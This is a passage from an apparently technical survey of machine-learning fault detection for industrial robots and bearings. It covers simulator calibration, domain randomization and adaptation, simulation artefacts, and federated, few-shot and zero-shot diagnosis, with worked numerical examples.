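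Petersen and colleagues then trained a model on the simulated runs and tested it on the real arms. One task was to recognise the stage of the pick-and-place cycle, such as lifting or releasing. In sessions where all seven scored stages appeared, the model reached 76% of the accuracy that real training data gave on the UR3, and 67% on the KR10. Over all sessions, the figures were 68% and 66%. Training on real recordings of the other robot worked much worse.

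The other task was to separate faulty runs from healthy ones. A detector trained and tested on the simulated UR3 had an AUROC of 0.947. On the real robots, detectors trained in simulation scored between 0.44 and 0.58, and none was distinguishable from guessing. Adding the simulated runs to 200 real ones lowered the AUROC from 0.686 to 0.583. Giving the two sources equal weight raised it to 0.681.

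Petersen and colleagues' explanation is that faults show up in motor effort, which their simulator reproduced worst. An arm with an unexpected load still follows the controller's commands almost exactly, but its motors work harder. They trained networks on recordings from another robot to predict a signal from the commanded motion, and treated large prediction errors as signs of a fault. Predicting joint torque gave an AUROC of 0.948, compared with 0.613 for joint position and speed. The failed transfer tests relied on the position and speed of the robot's tool. Even a detector trained on real UR3 runs scored only about 0.65 on those signals in one session, so simulated training could achieve little there.

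The real data were also flawed, because the recording program, the day and the speed setting partly predicted whether a run was faulty. On the KR10, the calendar day alone predicted faults with an AUROC of 0.937. Petersen and colleagues therefore tested within single sessions, which left small test sets.

### Calibration

Calibration means adjusting a simulator's parameters until its output matches real measurements. Engineers record the real machine, run the simulator under the same conditions, measure the mismatch and change the parameters to reduce it. They then check the result on recordings that they kept out of the fit. *Physical AI* gives the statistical version:

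p(parameters | real data) ∝ p(real data | parameters) × p(parameters)

The last factor represents what engineers know beforehand, such as datasheet values. The one before it measures how well the simulator reproduces the recordings with a given set of parameter values. The result is a range of plausible values, with more weight on the more likely ones.

The bearing simulator of Braig and colleagues shows what a fit can and cannot determine. When a rolling element passes over a damaged spot, the bearing rings briefly like a struck bell, with a displacement of:

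A × exp(−ζωt) × sin(ω′t + φ), where ω = √(k/m), ζ = c / (2√(mk)) and ω′ = ω√(1 − ζ²)

Here m is the mass, k the stiffness and c the damping, while A and φ set the size and timing of the ringing. Because the sensor records acceleration, Braig and colleagues fitted the second derivative of this curve to a measured fault in the bearing's outer race, the ring in which the rolling elements run. Doubling m, k and c together changes neither ω nor ζ, so a heavy, stiff bearing and a light, soft one can fit the recording equally well. This only becomes a problem when somebody uses the fitted simulator for a heavier load, where the true mass matters. *Physical AI* recommends experiments that separate the effects of such parameters, such as lifting known loads to determine inertia or reversing quickly to determine motor response.

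Petersen and colleagues calibrated their simulator for one fault on the UR3, in which the robot picked up a 1.2 kg box instead of the 0.6 kg box used in healthy runs. The controller assumed 1.5 kg in both cases. They set the simulated masses to their real values and adjusted when the extra weight appears, how the controller compensates for the load, and small delays in the commands. A detector trained only on the calibrated simulator then detected the real fault from motor current with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98, compared with 0.61 before calibration. From tracking error, it reached 0.76 to 0.79, and only after the simulator also reproduced the irregular timing of the real logger.

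They call this a case study, with good reason. The calibration used real recordings of the fault that the detector was supposed to find, including the test recordings. The time the gripper dwelt on the box also separated faulty from healthy runs perfectly. The team left those moments out of some tests but could not rule out a similar recording effect elsewhere. The calibrated simulator did not work for a payload fault on the KR10, where the extra weight shifted the motor current in the opposite direction.

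A plant that already has recordings of a fault may not need the simulator to detect it. Detectors trained directly on the real UR3 recordings scored 0.99 to 1.00 in motor current. Calibration would be more useful if a simulator fitted to one fault could produce others, or if healthy recordings were enough for the fit. One side result suggests the second may be possible. Petersen and colleagues fitted a simple linear model to healthy UR3 runs only and used it to generate training data, and the resulting detector reached 0.90 on real tracking error. This may have worked because healthy lifts already show how an arm responds to weight, but they would not show how it responds to a cracked gear.

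### Domain randomization

Domain randomization leaves some parameters uncertain on purpose. Engineers choose a range for each one, draw new values for every simulated run and train on all the runs together, so that reality looks like one more variation. The training goal is to minimise:

average over simulator parameters drawn from the chosen ranges of (the model's loss with those parameters)

Each simulated parameter should change as often as it does in reality. For example, a part's mass stays fixed during a run, while sensor noise changes with every reading. The ranges matter as much as the method, because a range that contains the true value helps little if few samples fall near that value.

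A wide range of simulated healthy conditions can also hide a fault from the detector. In healthy runs, the simulated UR3 carried parts weighing 0.30 to 1.20 kg, so the 1.2 kg box that counted as a fault in the real cell was within the simulated healthy range. This may have contributed to the failed transfer, although Petersen and colleagues did not test it.

The simulator varied friction, part positions and speed, but its faults still didn't transfer to the real robots. It kept the robots' link masses and motor settings fixed, so the randomization covered variation in the task better than variation in the robots themselves. Randomizing parameters also can't add a physical mechanism that the simulator leaves out, because every sample comes from the same equations.

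The evidence is better for images. *Domain generalization and synthetic data in object detection* (Hofmeijer, Fokkinga et al., 2026) reviews several studies in which adding variety to synthetic images improved detection in real ones more than adding realism did. The review is about recognising objects, with many examples from military vehicle detection. Shape and position matter most for recognising objects, and simulators reproduce those better than they reproduce forces.

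### Fine-tuning on a few real cases

Fine-tuning starts with a model trained on simulated faults and continues training on real ones. Braig and colleagues did it in three steps:

1. Train the whole network on labelled simulated recordings.
2. Freeze the early layers and train the later ones on labelled real recordings.
3. Unfreeze everything and train briefly on the same real recordings.

The tests covered four bearing set-ups, using two test rigs and three bearing types. The network had to tell a healthy bearing from one with a fault in the inner race, the outer race or a rolling element, so random guessing would give 25% accuracy. The table shows the average accuracy on real recordings for three kinds of network. The last column is for domain adaptation, which uses real recordings without their labels.

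| Network | Simulated data only | Real data only | Simulated, then fine-tuned on real | Simulated, adapted to unlabelled real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 49.2% | 91.4% | 92.3% | 49.4% |
| Convolutional | 59.7% | 92.0% | 92.8% | 56.7% |
| Temporal convolutional | 55.4% | 86.4% | 88.4% | 52.5% |

Fine-tuning improved accuracy by one or two points over real data alone, but these gains are weak evidence because the standard deviation between bearings and repetitions was 7 to 19 points. Braig and colleagues then cut the real data to a fifth, leaving about four training recordings per condition for each bearing set-up. Accuracy with real data alone fell to between 65% and 73%. Fine-tuning added 7.7 points for the convolutional network, 3.4 for the fully connected one and almost nothing for the third. Simulation therefore helped two of the three networks more when real data were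 scarce.

The simulator's parameters came from a measured outer-race fault, so it wasn't independent of real faults. Fine-tuning erased much of what the networks had learned in simulation. The convolutional network classified 97.3% of simulated test recordings correctly when trained only on simulated data, but 55.3% after fine-tuning. This would be a serious drawback for a fault that exists only in simulation, since the real recordings would have no examples of it to preserve what the network had learned. Braig and colleagues could not observe this because they had real training recordings of every fault in their tests.

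Training on simulated and real data at the same time can keep a model from forgetting the simulated faults. *Physical AI* describes a study of robots pushing objects in which this worked better than training on simulated data first and fine-tuning on real data afterwards. The result may not hold for fault detectors, because a policy that pushes an object and a detector that looks for a rare signature use their data differently.

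### Domain adaptation

Domain adaptation trains a model to produce similar internal features for simulated and real data. These features are the numbers that a network's early layers compute from a recording and its last layers use to reach a diagnosis. The real recordings often need no labels, which makes the method attractive to plants with plenty of unlabelled data.

One approach adds a penalty for the distance between the two sets of features. A common choice is the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

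MMD² = average k(simulated, simulated) + average k(real, real) − 2 × average k(simulated, real)

The function k measures how similar two recordings' features are. It equals 1 when they are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Suppose k is exp(−distance²), every simulated recording has a feature value of 0 and every real one has a value of 1. The first two averages are then 1 and the third is 0.37, so MMD² is 1 + 1 − 2 × 0.37 = 1.26. MMD² falls to zero when the two groups' features have the same distribution. Training minimises the diagnosis loss on simulated recordings plus a multiple of MMD².

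Adversarial training replaces the fixed formula with a second network that tries to tell simulated features from real ones. Its loss is:

total loss = diagnosis loss on simulated recordings − λ × domain loss on all recordings

The domain loss measures how badly the second network, called the domain classifier, guesses where a recording came from. Each training step works as follows:

1. The feature extractor turns a batch of simulated and real recordings into features.
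2. The label predictor diagnoses the simulated recordings, and both it and the extractor change to reduce its errors.
3. The domain classifier guesses the source of every recording and changes to guess better.
4. The domain classifier's correction signal passes back to the extractor with its sign reversed and multiplied by λ, so the extractor changes to make the guesses worse.

If the extractor succeeds, the domain classifier does no better than chance and its loss settles at about 0.69, the natural logarithm of 2. Chen and colleagues raised λ gradually, from 0 at the start of training to 0.46 a tenth of the way through and 0.99 at the halfway point, so the network could learn to recognise faults before it was strongly pushed to hide the source of the data.

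The training set contained 3,600 simulated recordings, 400 for each of nine conditions (healthy, or one of four motors stuck or slightly off position). Training also used the signals from the 90 real recordings, but not their labels. Adversarial training raised a convolutional network's accuracy on the real robot from 70.00% to 80.22%, or about nine more correct diagnoses out of 90. With so little real data, no network trained on it alone exceeded 18.1% accuracy.

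Much of the improvement came from the healthy class. The ordinary network almost never recognised a healthy robot, mistaking it for one whose motor was slightly off position. Adaptation raised the F1 score for the healthy class, a measure that combines precision and recall, from 0.07 to 0.67. In a plant, that would mean fewer false alarms. However, the 90 recordings that guided the adaptation were also the test set, so the study does not show how well the model would work on new recordings from the same robot.

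Adversarial training brought Braig and colleagues no such gain. It scored slightly below training on simulated data alone for two of the three networks and level with it for the third. In *FactoryNet*, four attempts at adaptation also failed to make faults detectable. One method, which matches how the features vary together, made the simulated and real features almost indistinguishable, but the detector's AUROC rose only from 0.501 to 0.519. Aligning features can't add information about a fault if the simulator never produced the right signature.

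Completely hiding whether data is simulated or real may not be desirable. In the pushing study that *Physical AI* describes, the best policies could still distinguish simulated inputs from real ones. A later analysis attributed this to the need to share knowledge between the two settings while still applying the right physics to each.

### When the real data contain no faults

There is also a mathematical reason to expect harm from matching simulated and real features when the unlabelled real data are nearly all healthy, as they would be in most plants. Suppose half the simulated recordings show a fault and none of the real ones do. If training makes the two sets of features identical, the last layers of the network must raise alarms at the same rate, a, on both, because the features are their only input. The error rate is at least the difference between a and 0.5 on the simulated recordings,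 and a on the real ones, where every alarm is false. The two error rates therefore add up to at least 0.5, however good the network is.

Training on simulated labels keeps the simulated errors low, which pushes a towards 0.5. The model would then raise an alarm on about half of all healthy real recordings. A small λ would stop the alignment well short of this extreme, but the alignment would do less to close the gap. Fink and colleagues list this kind of damage, called negative transfer, among the main limits of simulated training data.

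The robot twin fits the argument, since adaptation helped there and the real recordings included all nine conditions. But having the faults in the real data is not enough, because the bearing data also contained nearly all the faults in equal shares and adaptation still didn't help. Braig and colleagues suggest that alignment without labels is part of the problem, because it can match the overall feature distributions while pairing, say, simulated inner-race faults with real outer-race ones. Alignment may also discard useful detail, since the convolutional network's accuracy on simulated recordings fell from 97.3% to 91.2% with adversarial training.

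Ji and colleagues provide a partial counterexample. They had real recordings of their off-centre motor at six severities, but used only the mildest and the most severe for alignment and tested on the four in between. They used optimal transport, which moves simulated examples towards real ones while keeping the total distance moved as small as possible. With no load, the typical error was 5.7 percentage points, compared with 6.8 for simulation alone and 9.2 for real data alone. With the motor loaded, it fell from over 20 to 5.6. Alignment can therefore work with some severities missing. But the missing ones lay between the two used for alignment, which is an easier case than a kind of fault that is absent from the real data.

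None of these studies removed the faults from the real data and repeated the adaptation, which would test the argument directly. The bearing study came close, because in one of its four set-ups the real data had no outer-race faults although the simulated data did, but Braig and colleagues report only averages over all four. Until someone runs that test, a plant whose recordings almost all come from healthy machines has good reason to avoid aligning them with a simulated set full of faults.

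A safer procedure would align simulated healthy recordings with real healthy ones and apply the same correction to the simulated faults, but the gap between simulated and real data may differ from one fault to another. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this argument for bearings in *Digital Twin-Driven Adaptive Sim-to-Real Alignment via Reinforcement Learning*, because each kind of damage produces impacts with their own rhythm and frequencies. They used a reinforcement-learning agent to shift and rescale the simulated features step by step, rewarding it for lowering the MMD to real data and for keeping the fault classes apart.

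On a public set of bearings run until they failed, a fixed MMD penalty raised accuracy from 80.28% to 81.97%. The learned correction raised it further to 88.13%, and other changes to training brought it to 90.47%. Wang and colleagues also found that all three simulated fault types lay almost the same distance from their real counterparts along the main direction of variation, between 1.23 and 1.24. A good common correction might therefore have achieved much of the gain, which weakens the case for correcting each fault separately.

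The method also needs real faults, which supplied 45% of the fault examples in the main experiment. The simulated training did not automatically carry over to another bearing dataset. A simple classifier reached 86.1% on features from the simulation-trained network and 85.5% on features from the aligned network, compared with 89.1% on features from an untrained network. The network beat the untrained one only after training with real recordings, when it reached 92.8%.

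### Fingerprints of simulated data

In the last stage of training, Wang and colleagues used only real recordings for the healthy class and mixed simulated recordings into the fault classes. Plants are likely to do the same, since healthy recordings are plentiful. But if every healthy example is real and every faulty one is simulated, anything that distinguishes simulated from real data also distinguishes the classes. The model can then learn to recognize simulated data instead of faults. A smoother background, a more regular clock or the 8-millisecond offset in the *FactoryNet* logs would separate the classes just as well as the fault does, and may be easier to learn.

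A model trained on simulated faults and real healthy recordings may learn to tell simulated from real instead of faulty from healthy. It would still pass any test built from the same mixture. In use, every recording is real, so the model would call every machine healthy, including the faulty ones. Its low false-alarm rate would make the problem harder to notice.

Wang and colleagues found the expected pattern. When real recordings made up only 10% of the fault examples, the model recognised 92.3% of healthy bearings but 72.8% of inner-race faults and 69.0% of rolling-element faults. About a third of the bearings it called healthy were faulty. With 50% real examples, it recognised 98.0% of inner-race faults. They attribute the errors to the shortage of real faults, which left the boundaries between classes poorly defined. The experiment can't show whether the errors came from this shortage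 or from a fingerprint in the simulated data, because raising the share of real faults fixes both.

Visual inspection has a similar problem. *Effectiveness of Synthetic Defects for Anomaly Detection in Industrial Small Load Carriers* (2026) describes a classifier for the reusable boxes that carry parts around factories. When trained on real images of good boxes and only synthetic defects, it had an AUROC of 0.70 on real defects. Adding 5% of the real defects raised this to 0.81, and adding 10% raised it to 0.88. For one type of box, the synthetic defects differed from good images in a direction 73 degrees away from that of the real defects, where 90 degrees would mean no relation. On a standard benchmark of surface textures, synthetic defects alone did as well as a training set with 10% real ones (0.995 against 0.994). Training only on synthetic defects can therefore work well, and some of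 the loss on the boxes may come from synthetic defects that look unrealistic.

One way to simulate a defect is to blend a patch into an image and soften its edges. *Anomaly Detection by Effectively Leveraging Synthetic Images* (2025) notes that this often leaves interpolation artefacts, which may keep a detector from learning what real defects look like.

Hofmeijer and colleagues suggest the fingerprint explanation for the related finding that adding a few real images to a synthetic set can substantially improve detection. They present it as only one possibility, alongside errors in modelling the sensor or the scene, and the studies they cite include one on military vehicles. Their review therefore supports the idea for factories only by analogy.

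The direct remedy is to produce healthy and faulty examples in the same way. When Petersen and colleagues calibrated their simulator, they paired each simulated fault run with a healthy simulated twin, so the simulator's quirks appeared equally in both classes and could not help a model tell them apart. For images, engineers can paste patches of good surface into good images with the same blending tool they use for defects. Wang and colleagues argue against simulated healthy recordings because such recordings would blur a class that already has ample real data. But they kept the healthy class real in every version of their model that they compared, so they did not measure how much that choice helped or hurt.

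An engineer can test for simulation artifacts without any real fault data by training a classifier to tell simulated healthy recordings from real healthy ones. If the classifier separates them easily, a detector trained on real healthy recordings and simulated faults can rely on the same differences rather than on signs of a fault.

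## How federated training passes a fault from one site to another

Simulated faults often lack the signature of real ones. Another plant may have recordings of the real fault, and federated learning can train a model on them without moving them. Google researchers invented the basic method for mobile phones, whose data are often too private or too large to collect. They introduced it, and the term "federated learning", in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2016).

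### Who takes part and what they exchange

Industrial federations are usually "cross-silo", meaning each site is an organisation or one of its plants. *Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Huang, Huang and Liu, 2022) puts the typical number of sites at under a hundred. A federation of phones, by contrast, can have millions of members.

The sites may all belong to one firm, which could legally pool its data but may lack the network capacity. A machine with three sensor channels, each read 12,000 times a second at four bytes a reading, produces about 12 gigabytes a day. The sites may also be customers of one equipment maker, which can run the server. Competitors can also form a federation, but they have the least reason to trust each other. Russell and Wang (2023), in *Maximizing Model Generalization for Machine Condition Monitoring*, note that manufacturers may refuse to join for fear of model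 poisoning, in which a member sends updates that corrupt the shared model.

In the basic method, a site sends out only its model's parameters and the number of examples it trained on. The recordings and their labels stay on site, although parameters can still leak information about them. Some newer methods also send information that competing companies might prefer to keep private, such as the average features of each fault or a list of the faults a site has had.

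### Federated averaging

Each round of federated averaging, or FedAvg, has four steps:

1. The server sends the current model to every site. In the first round, its parameters are random.
2. Each site trains the model on its own recordings for a fixed number of small batches.
3. Each site returns its changed parameters and the number of examples it used.
4. The server averages the parameters, giving more weight to sites that used more examples.

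If site 1 used a₁ examples, site 2 used a₂, and so on, the average is:

new model = (a₁ × model₁ + a₂ × model₂ + …) / (a₁ + a₂ + …)

A small model shows how this transfers a fault. Suppose each window of sensor data comes down to one number x, the vibration level, which is 1 on a healthy machine and 5 on a faulty one. The model has two parameters, a weight w and an offset b, and computes:

fault probability = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w × x + b)))

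Site A has 150 healthy windows and no faulty ones. Site B has 50 of each. Both sites start from w = 0 and b = 0, so the model gives every window a fault probability of 0.5. The error on a window is the model's probability minus the right answer (0 for healthy, 1 for faulty), so it is 0.5 on healthy windows and −0.5 on faulty ones. With a step size of 1, a training step lowers w by the average of error × x, and b by the average error.

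At site A, both averages are 0.5, so w and b each become −0.5. At site B, the average of error × x is (0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 5) / 2 = −1, so w rises to 1. The errors cancel out, so b stays at 0. The server then gives site A a weight of 150/250 = 0.6 and site B a weight of 0.4:

w = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 1 = 0.1
b = 0.6 × (−0.5) + 0.4 × 0 = −0.3

| Model | w | b | Fault probability, healthy window | Fault probability, faulty window |
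|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| Site A after its step | −0.5 | −0.5 | 27% | 5% |
| Site B after its step | 1 | 0 | 73% | 99% |
| Average | 0.1 | −0.3 | 45% | 55% |

On its own, site A's model would have classified the fault as healthy with 95% confidence, because it had learned to classify everything as healthy. The averaged model rates the faulty window as more suspicious than the healthy one, although site A received only two numbers from the server. A second round widens the gap to 41% for the healthy window and 59% for the faulty one. The transfer is fragile because plain averaging dilutes rare faults. If site A had used 300 windows, the first round would have given the faulty window a fault probability of only 27%.

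### Pooling, handing over a model, and vertical federation

In this example, one training step on all 250 windows pooled together also gives w = 0.1 and b = −0.3. The two methods give different results when sites take many steps between averages, which they do to reduce communication. McMahan and colleagues needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds this way than when they averaged after every step. Pooling also lets engineers look at the recordings, whereas in a federation nobody can check whether another site labelled a fault correctly.

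If site B instead trained a model by itself and gave site A a copy, the model would fit only site B's machines, because site A's healthy recordings would not have influenced it. In the example, site B's model gives a healthy window a fault probability of 73%, so site A would get constant false alarms. Many federations combine shared and local training by adapting the shared model at each site. *DiagNet* (2022) does this for machine faults and reports an accuracy gain of up to 28% when data are scarce.

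So far, all sites have measured the same quantities on different machines. *Federated Machine Learning* (2019) calls this horizontal federation and distinguishes it from vertical federation, in which the sites hold different measurements of the same items. For example, a foundry may know the melt temperature of each casting while its customer knows which castings cracked. FedAvg doesn't work here because the two models take different inputs, so the partners usually combine partial results for each casting instead.

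*FedLED* (2023) uses vertical federation to transfer fault diagnosis to newly installed equipment without fault labels, and reports up to 4.13 times the accuracy of earlier methods. Part of its training pushes the mix of diagnoses at the new site towards the mix of faults at the old one. If the new machines were nearly all healthy, this would push the model towards false alarms. Aligning faulty simulated data with healthy real data causes false alarms for the same reason.

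### Where the missing fault was recorded

How much a plant gains from federated training depends on which other sites have recorded the fault it hasn't seen. If another site has recorded it, federated training can pass it on, as it did from site B to site A. If several sites have recorded it, but at other loads or on other machines, the shared model also has to learn which parts of the fault's signature stay the same when conditions change. If no site has recorded it, no update contains information about it, so federated training can help only indirectly, by giving the model a better picture of healthy operation or features that happen to separate the new fault from everything else.

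Published tests can blur the difference between recognising a known fault under new conditions and noticing a fault that was missing from training. In *SeaCausal-FL*, Qiu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) treated 15 recordings of marine engine faults as if each came from a different ship. In one experiment, they removed all recordings at one engine load from training and tested on that load, which is a fair test of whether a model recognises known faults under new conditions. Their method held up well, while several of its six rivals did much worse at 85% load. In another experiment, they removed one type of fault from training but scored the model only on the remaining types. The result shows that the gap in the training data did little damage to the other diagnoses. As Qiu and colleagues point out, the experiment did not test whether the model would notice the missing fault.

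Sites can most directly catch a fault that none of them has recorded by training a shared model of healthy operation and flagging departures from it. Healthy operation differs between sites, so *On the Tradeoffs of On-Device Generative Models in Federated Predictive Maintenance Systems* (2026) studies which parts of such a model they should share and which they should keep local. The benefit is hard to measure because, according to Nosrati, Uray and colleagues (2026) in *Federated Learning for Multivariate Time Series Anomaly Detection in Industrial Automation*, no existing dataset is at once large enough, accurately labeled and free of common flaws.

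### Two sites with different motor faults

Russell and Wang ran an early experiment on whether sites with different faults can help each other. They recorded a motor on a laboratory test rig in eight conditions: normal, damaged bearings, four rotor problems (bowed, broken, misaligned and unbalanced), a lost electrical phase and unbalanced voltage. The motor ran at two speeds and two loads, with two vibration sensors and a current clamp attached. Two sites each received recordings of two conditions, with no overlap, so neither site had recordings of the remaining four conditions.

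The sites trained either with supervised learning, which used the labels, or with a self-supervised method called Barlow Twins, which did not. Barlow Twins makes two altered copies of each window by shifting it in time, rescaling it and blanking out part of it. The network learns to produce matching features for both copies, while a penalty keeps the features from duplicating each other. Russell and Wang ran both kinds of training with and without FedAvg, on five allocations of conditions with five random starting points each, for a total of 100 runs. The federated runs lasted 1,000 rounds, with 20 batches per site in each round.

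| Training | Site 1 | Site 2 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate | 70.7% | 64.4% | 67.6% |
| Supervised, federated | 73.8% | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Self-supervised, separate | 80.8% | 84.1% | 82.4% |
| Self-supervised, federated | 83.7% | 83.6% | 83.7% |

Federation added 6.1 points to supervised training but only 1.3 to self-supervised training, a gain smaller than the spread between runs (2.0 to 3.5 points). Site 2 did slightly worse with self-supervised federation than alone. Dropping the labels helped more, adding 14.8 points without any exchange between the sites.

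These accuracies measure how separable the conditions are once somebody has labelled them, not whether a model would detect a new fault. To score each network, Russell and Wang froze it and trained a simple classifier on its features, using labelled examples of all eight conditions. They call this classifier "privileged" and say that nobody could deploy it in practice. A plant that has never recorded a lost phase has no labelled examples of one to train it on.

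Federation also improved accuracy on some faults that neither site had recorded. In one example, site 1 had trained on normal operation and a bowed rotor, and site 2 on a broken rotor and damaged bearings. Federation raised site 1's accuracy on the lost phase from 90.5% to 97.8%, and on the misaligned rotor from 63.9% to 71.4%. But the set-up was unlike a factory, where nearly all recordings come from healthy machines. In three of the five allocations, neither site had any recordings of healthy machines.

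### Diagnosing faults at a factory outside the federation

*FedIFL* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later tested this transfer directly, using recordings from 15 working motor systems on steel production lines in four factories. The motors had four kinds of fault between them, but no factory had experienced all four. The team trained only on data from three factories and tested on the fourth. FedAvg averaged 78.7% accuracy and fell below 70% in some tests, while the paper's method averaged 97.0%.

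In this method, each factory also trains a small generator that turns random noise and a fault label into artificial features resembling those of its real recordings. The other factories download the generator and train on its output, which can give them examples of faults they have never had. This works only if the network learns similar features for the same fault in every factory. Without the part of the training that enforces this, accuracy fell to 73.5%, below plain FedAvg.

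Two of the four tests come close to the simple case of sites A and B. In both, the test factory had worn coupling elements, a fault that only one of the three training factories had recorded. The averages cover all faults and healthy operation together, so they don't show how often the model caught that fault.

### Few-shot diagnosis

Sometimes a plant has one or a few examples of a fault. Few-shot methods train a model to learn quickly from them, usually by meta-learning, in which the model practises adapting to small sets of examples. Cui, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Federated Meta-Learning for Few-Shot Fault Diagnosis with Representation Encoding*, do this across sites. Each training site divides its labelled recordings into a small support set and a query set, and then:

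1. It takes a trial training step on the support set, which changes the parameters from W to W′ = W − α × (gradient of the support loss at W).
2. It measures the loss of W′ on the query set.
3. It goes back to W and changes it in the direction that would have made the loss in step 2 smaller.

Training therefore favours starting parameters that work well after one training step on a few examples. Cui and colleagues apply this only to the network's last layers, which make the diagnosis. Each site first trains the early layers in the ordinary way, and the server averages all the layers as in FedAvg. A new site then adapts the shared model to its own few examples.

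They tested this on laboratory bearing recordings from Case Western Reserve University (CWRU) and Jiangnan University (JNU), training on one collection and testing on the other. The model had to recognise four conditions, so guessing would give 25% accuracy. "Fine-tuned" means the model trained further on the new site's examples. FedProx is a variant of FedAvg that keeps each site's model close to the shared one.

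| Method | CWRU to JNU, 1 example per condition | CWRU to JNU, 5 examples | JNU to CWRU, 1 example | JNU to CWRU, 5 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FedAvg | 45.0% | 45.7% | 49.9% | 50.5% |
| FedAvg, fine-tuned | 50.8% | 54.2% | 60.3% | 67.5% |
| FedProx, fine-tuned | 51.7% | 53.3% | 63.9% | 72.3% |
| Meta-learning | 68.1% | 69.2% | 78.6% | 90.6% |

The gain over the other methods is large, but a model that misdiagnoses almost a third of the JNU recordings is not ready for use in a plant. The gain was smaller when the machine stayed the same and only its load and speed were new. With one example per condition on the CWRU bearings, meta-learning reached 91.4% and fine-tuned FedProx reached 88.1%.

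The new machines had the same four conditions as the training sites and supplied at least one labelled example of each. The study therefore shows that a federation can adapt to known faults on an unfamiliar machine. It doesn't test a kind of fault that no site has recorded. *BayPrAnoMeta* (2026) extends few-shot learning to defects in product images and includes a federated version.

### Zero-shot diagnosis

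Zero-shot diagnosis tries to name a fault with no recorded examples at all, using a description of it. Engineers write a table with a row for each fault and a column for each attribute, such as whether the fault affects temperature. *Addressing Domain Shift via Knowledge Space Sharing* (2023) sets this out formally. The rows for unrecorded faults can be available from the start, because they describe the kind of fault and don't depend on any recording. In this made-up example, nobody has recorded the last fault:

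| Fault | Affects temperature | Affects flow | Develops gradually |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden heater failure | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Sudden blockage | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Slow pump wear | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Slow heater decay (no recordings) | 1 | 0 | 1 |

A model trained on the recorded faults predicts each attribute from the sensor signals. Suppose it gives a new recording the scores 0.8, 0.1 and 0.7. The squared distance to the row for slow heater decay is 0.2² + 0.1² + 0.3² = 0.14, and the next nearest row, sudden heater failure, is at 0.54. The model therefore diagnoses slow heater decay, a fault it never trained on.

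Federation helps because one site may not have varied enough data to learn the attributes. If the three recorded faults had occurred at three different plants, only the plant with the worn pump would have had an example of a gradual fault. Attributes also give the sites a common target. *Distributed Zero-Shot Learning* (2025), which works with images, argues that sites with different classes move towards a shared optimum when they all predict the same attributes, but drift towards local ones when they only average their classifiers.

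Zero-shot models tend to misclassify unrecorded faults as recorded ones because they are trained only on recorded faults. *Federated Generalized Zero-Sample Industrial Fault Diagnosis Across Multisource Domains* (Cai, Yin and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a gate that separates signals of recorded faults from those of unrecorded ones. Each site extracts features from its own signals, and the server aligns these features across sites and links them to the fault attributes in both directions. In two industrial cases, the method improved diagnosis when recorded and unrecorded faults occurred together.

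Zero-shot diagnosis still needs somebody to describe the fault beforehand. Engineers could have done that for a slowly failing heater but not for the foreign polymer in TSMC's photoresist. For faults that nobody foresaw, a federation can at least train a model to detect that a fault is unfamiliar. In *PD-FedOS* (2026), the sites share the average features of each known fault, and the model marks a recording as unknown if it lies too far from all of them. An engineer still has to identify the fault. On two sets of aircraft-engine rotor data, the model was more accurate than the six methods it was compared with, both with and without unknown faults.

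## Keeping rare faults from being averaged away

FedAvg weights each site by the amount of data it has, so a fault that only one site has recorded can have almost no influence on the shared model. Suppose 20 plants each have 10,000 windows of sensor data, and 50 of one plant's windows show a fault that the other 19 plants have never had. The fault makes up 0.5% of that plant's data, and the plant holds 5% of all the data, so the fault gets 0.5% × 5% = 0.025% of the weight in the objective that the plants minimise together.

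Suppose the shared model starts by giving every window a fault probability of 0.00025. Learning to recognise the fault perfectly would lower the shared loss by only about 0.0023. If the plant trained alone, starting from its own fault rate of 0.005, the same improvement would lower its loss by about 0.031, which is 13 times as much. Each additional plant without the fault makes the fault a smaller share of the training data.

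Reweighting the loss helps less in federated training than it would at a plant training alone. If one plant gives its 50 fault windows the same total weight as its 9,950 healthy ones, the fault makes up half of its local loss. But the server still gives that plant's model a weight of 5%, so the fault's share of the shared objective rises only to 2.5%, and no local weighting could raise it above 5%.

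### What local training does to a missing fault

Besides dilution, FedAvg has a problem with drift. Each site takes many training steps between averages, so the sites' models drift apart when their machines, conditions or recorded faults differ. Researchers call these differences heterogeneity or "non-IID data".

The drift does most harm in the output layer, the last layer of the network, which has one row of weights for each class. Multiplying a row by a window's features gives the score for that class. Li, Song and colleagues (2024), in *MAP*, write one training step for the row of a fault as:

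new row = old row + η × (sum of (1 − p) × h over windows with the fault) − η × (sum of p × h over all other windows)

Here h is a window's features, p is the probability the model assigns to the fault, and η is the step size. The first sum pulls the row towards the fault's features, and the second pushes it away from the features of all other windows. At a plant without the fault, the first sum is empty, so the update only pushes the row away from the features of the windows it has.

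The one-number model from the FedAvg example shows how much damage this can do. The vibration level x is 1 on a healthy machine and 5 on a faulty one, and the fault score is w × x + b. Suppose earlier rounds have produced a good model with w = 2.3 and b = −6.9. A plant with only healthy windows then trains it further with a step size of 1:

| Local steps | Fault probability, healthy window | Fault probability, faulty window |
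|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 99% |
| 10 | 0.8% | 98% |
| 100 | 0.3% | 78% |
| 1,000 | 0.05% | 1% |

Every step improves the model on the plant's own data, so the plant's loss does not counteract the damage. Training lowers w and b by equal amounts, and the drop in w reduces a faulty window's score five times as much as a healthy window's. After 1,000 steps, the score of a faulty window has fallen from 4.6 to −4.6 at each of the 19 plants. For the average of the 20 models to give the fault even a 50% probability, the remaining plant's model would have to score the window at about 87. If the server averaged after every step, that plant would begin to correct the model as soon as the model started missing the fault.

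When Li and colleagues trained an image classifier on eight of ten classes, the output rows of the two missing classes were almost identical after one pass through the data. A plant with no examples of two faults may therefore return a model that can hardly tell them apart. *Federated Learning with Label Distribution Skew via Logits Calibration* (2022) describes a similar bias for classes with only a few examples at a site.

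### Weighting each fault's output row

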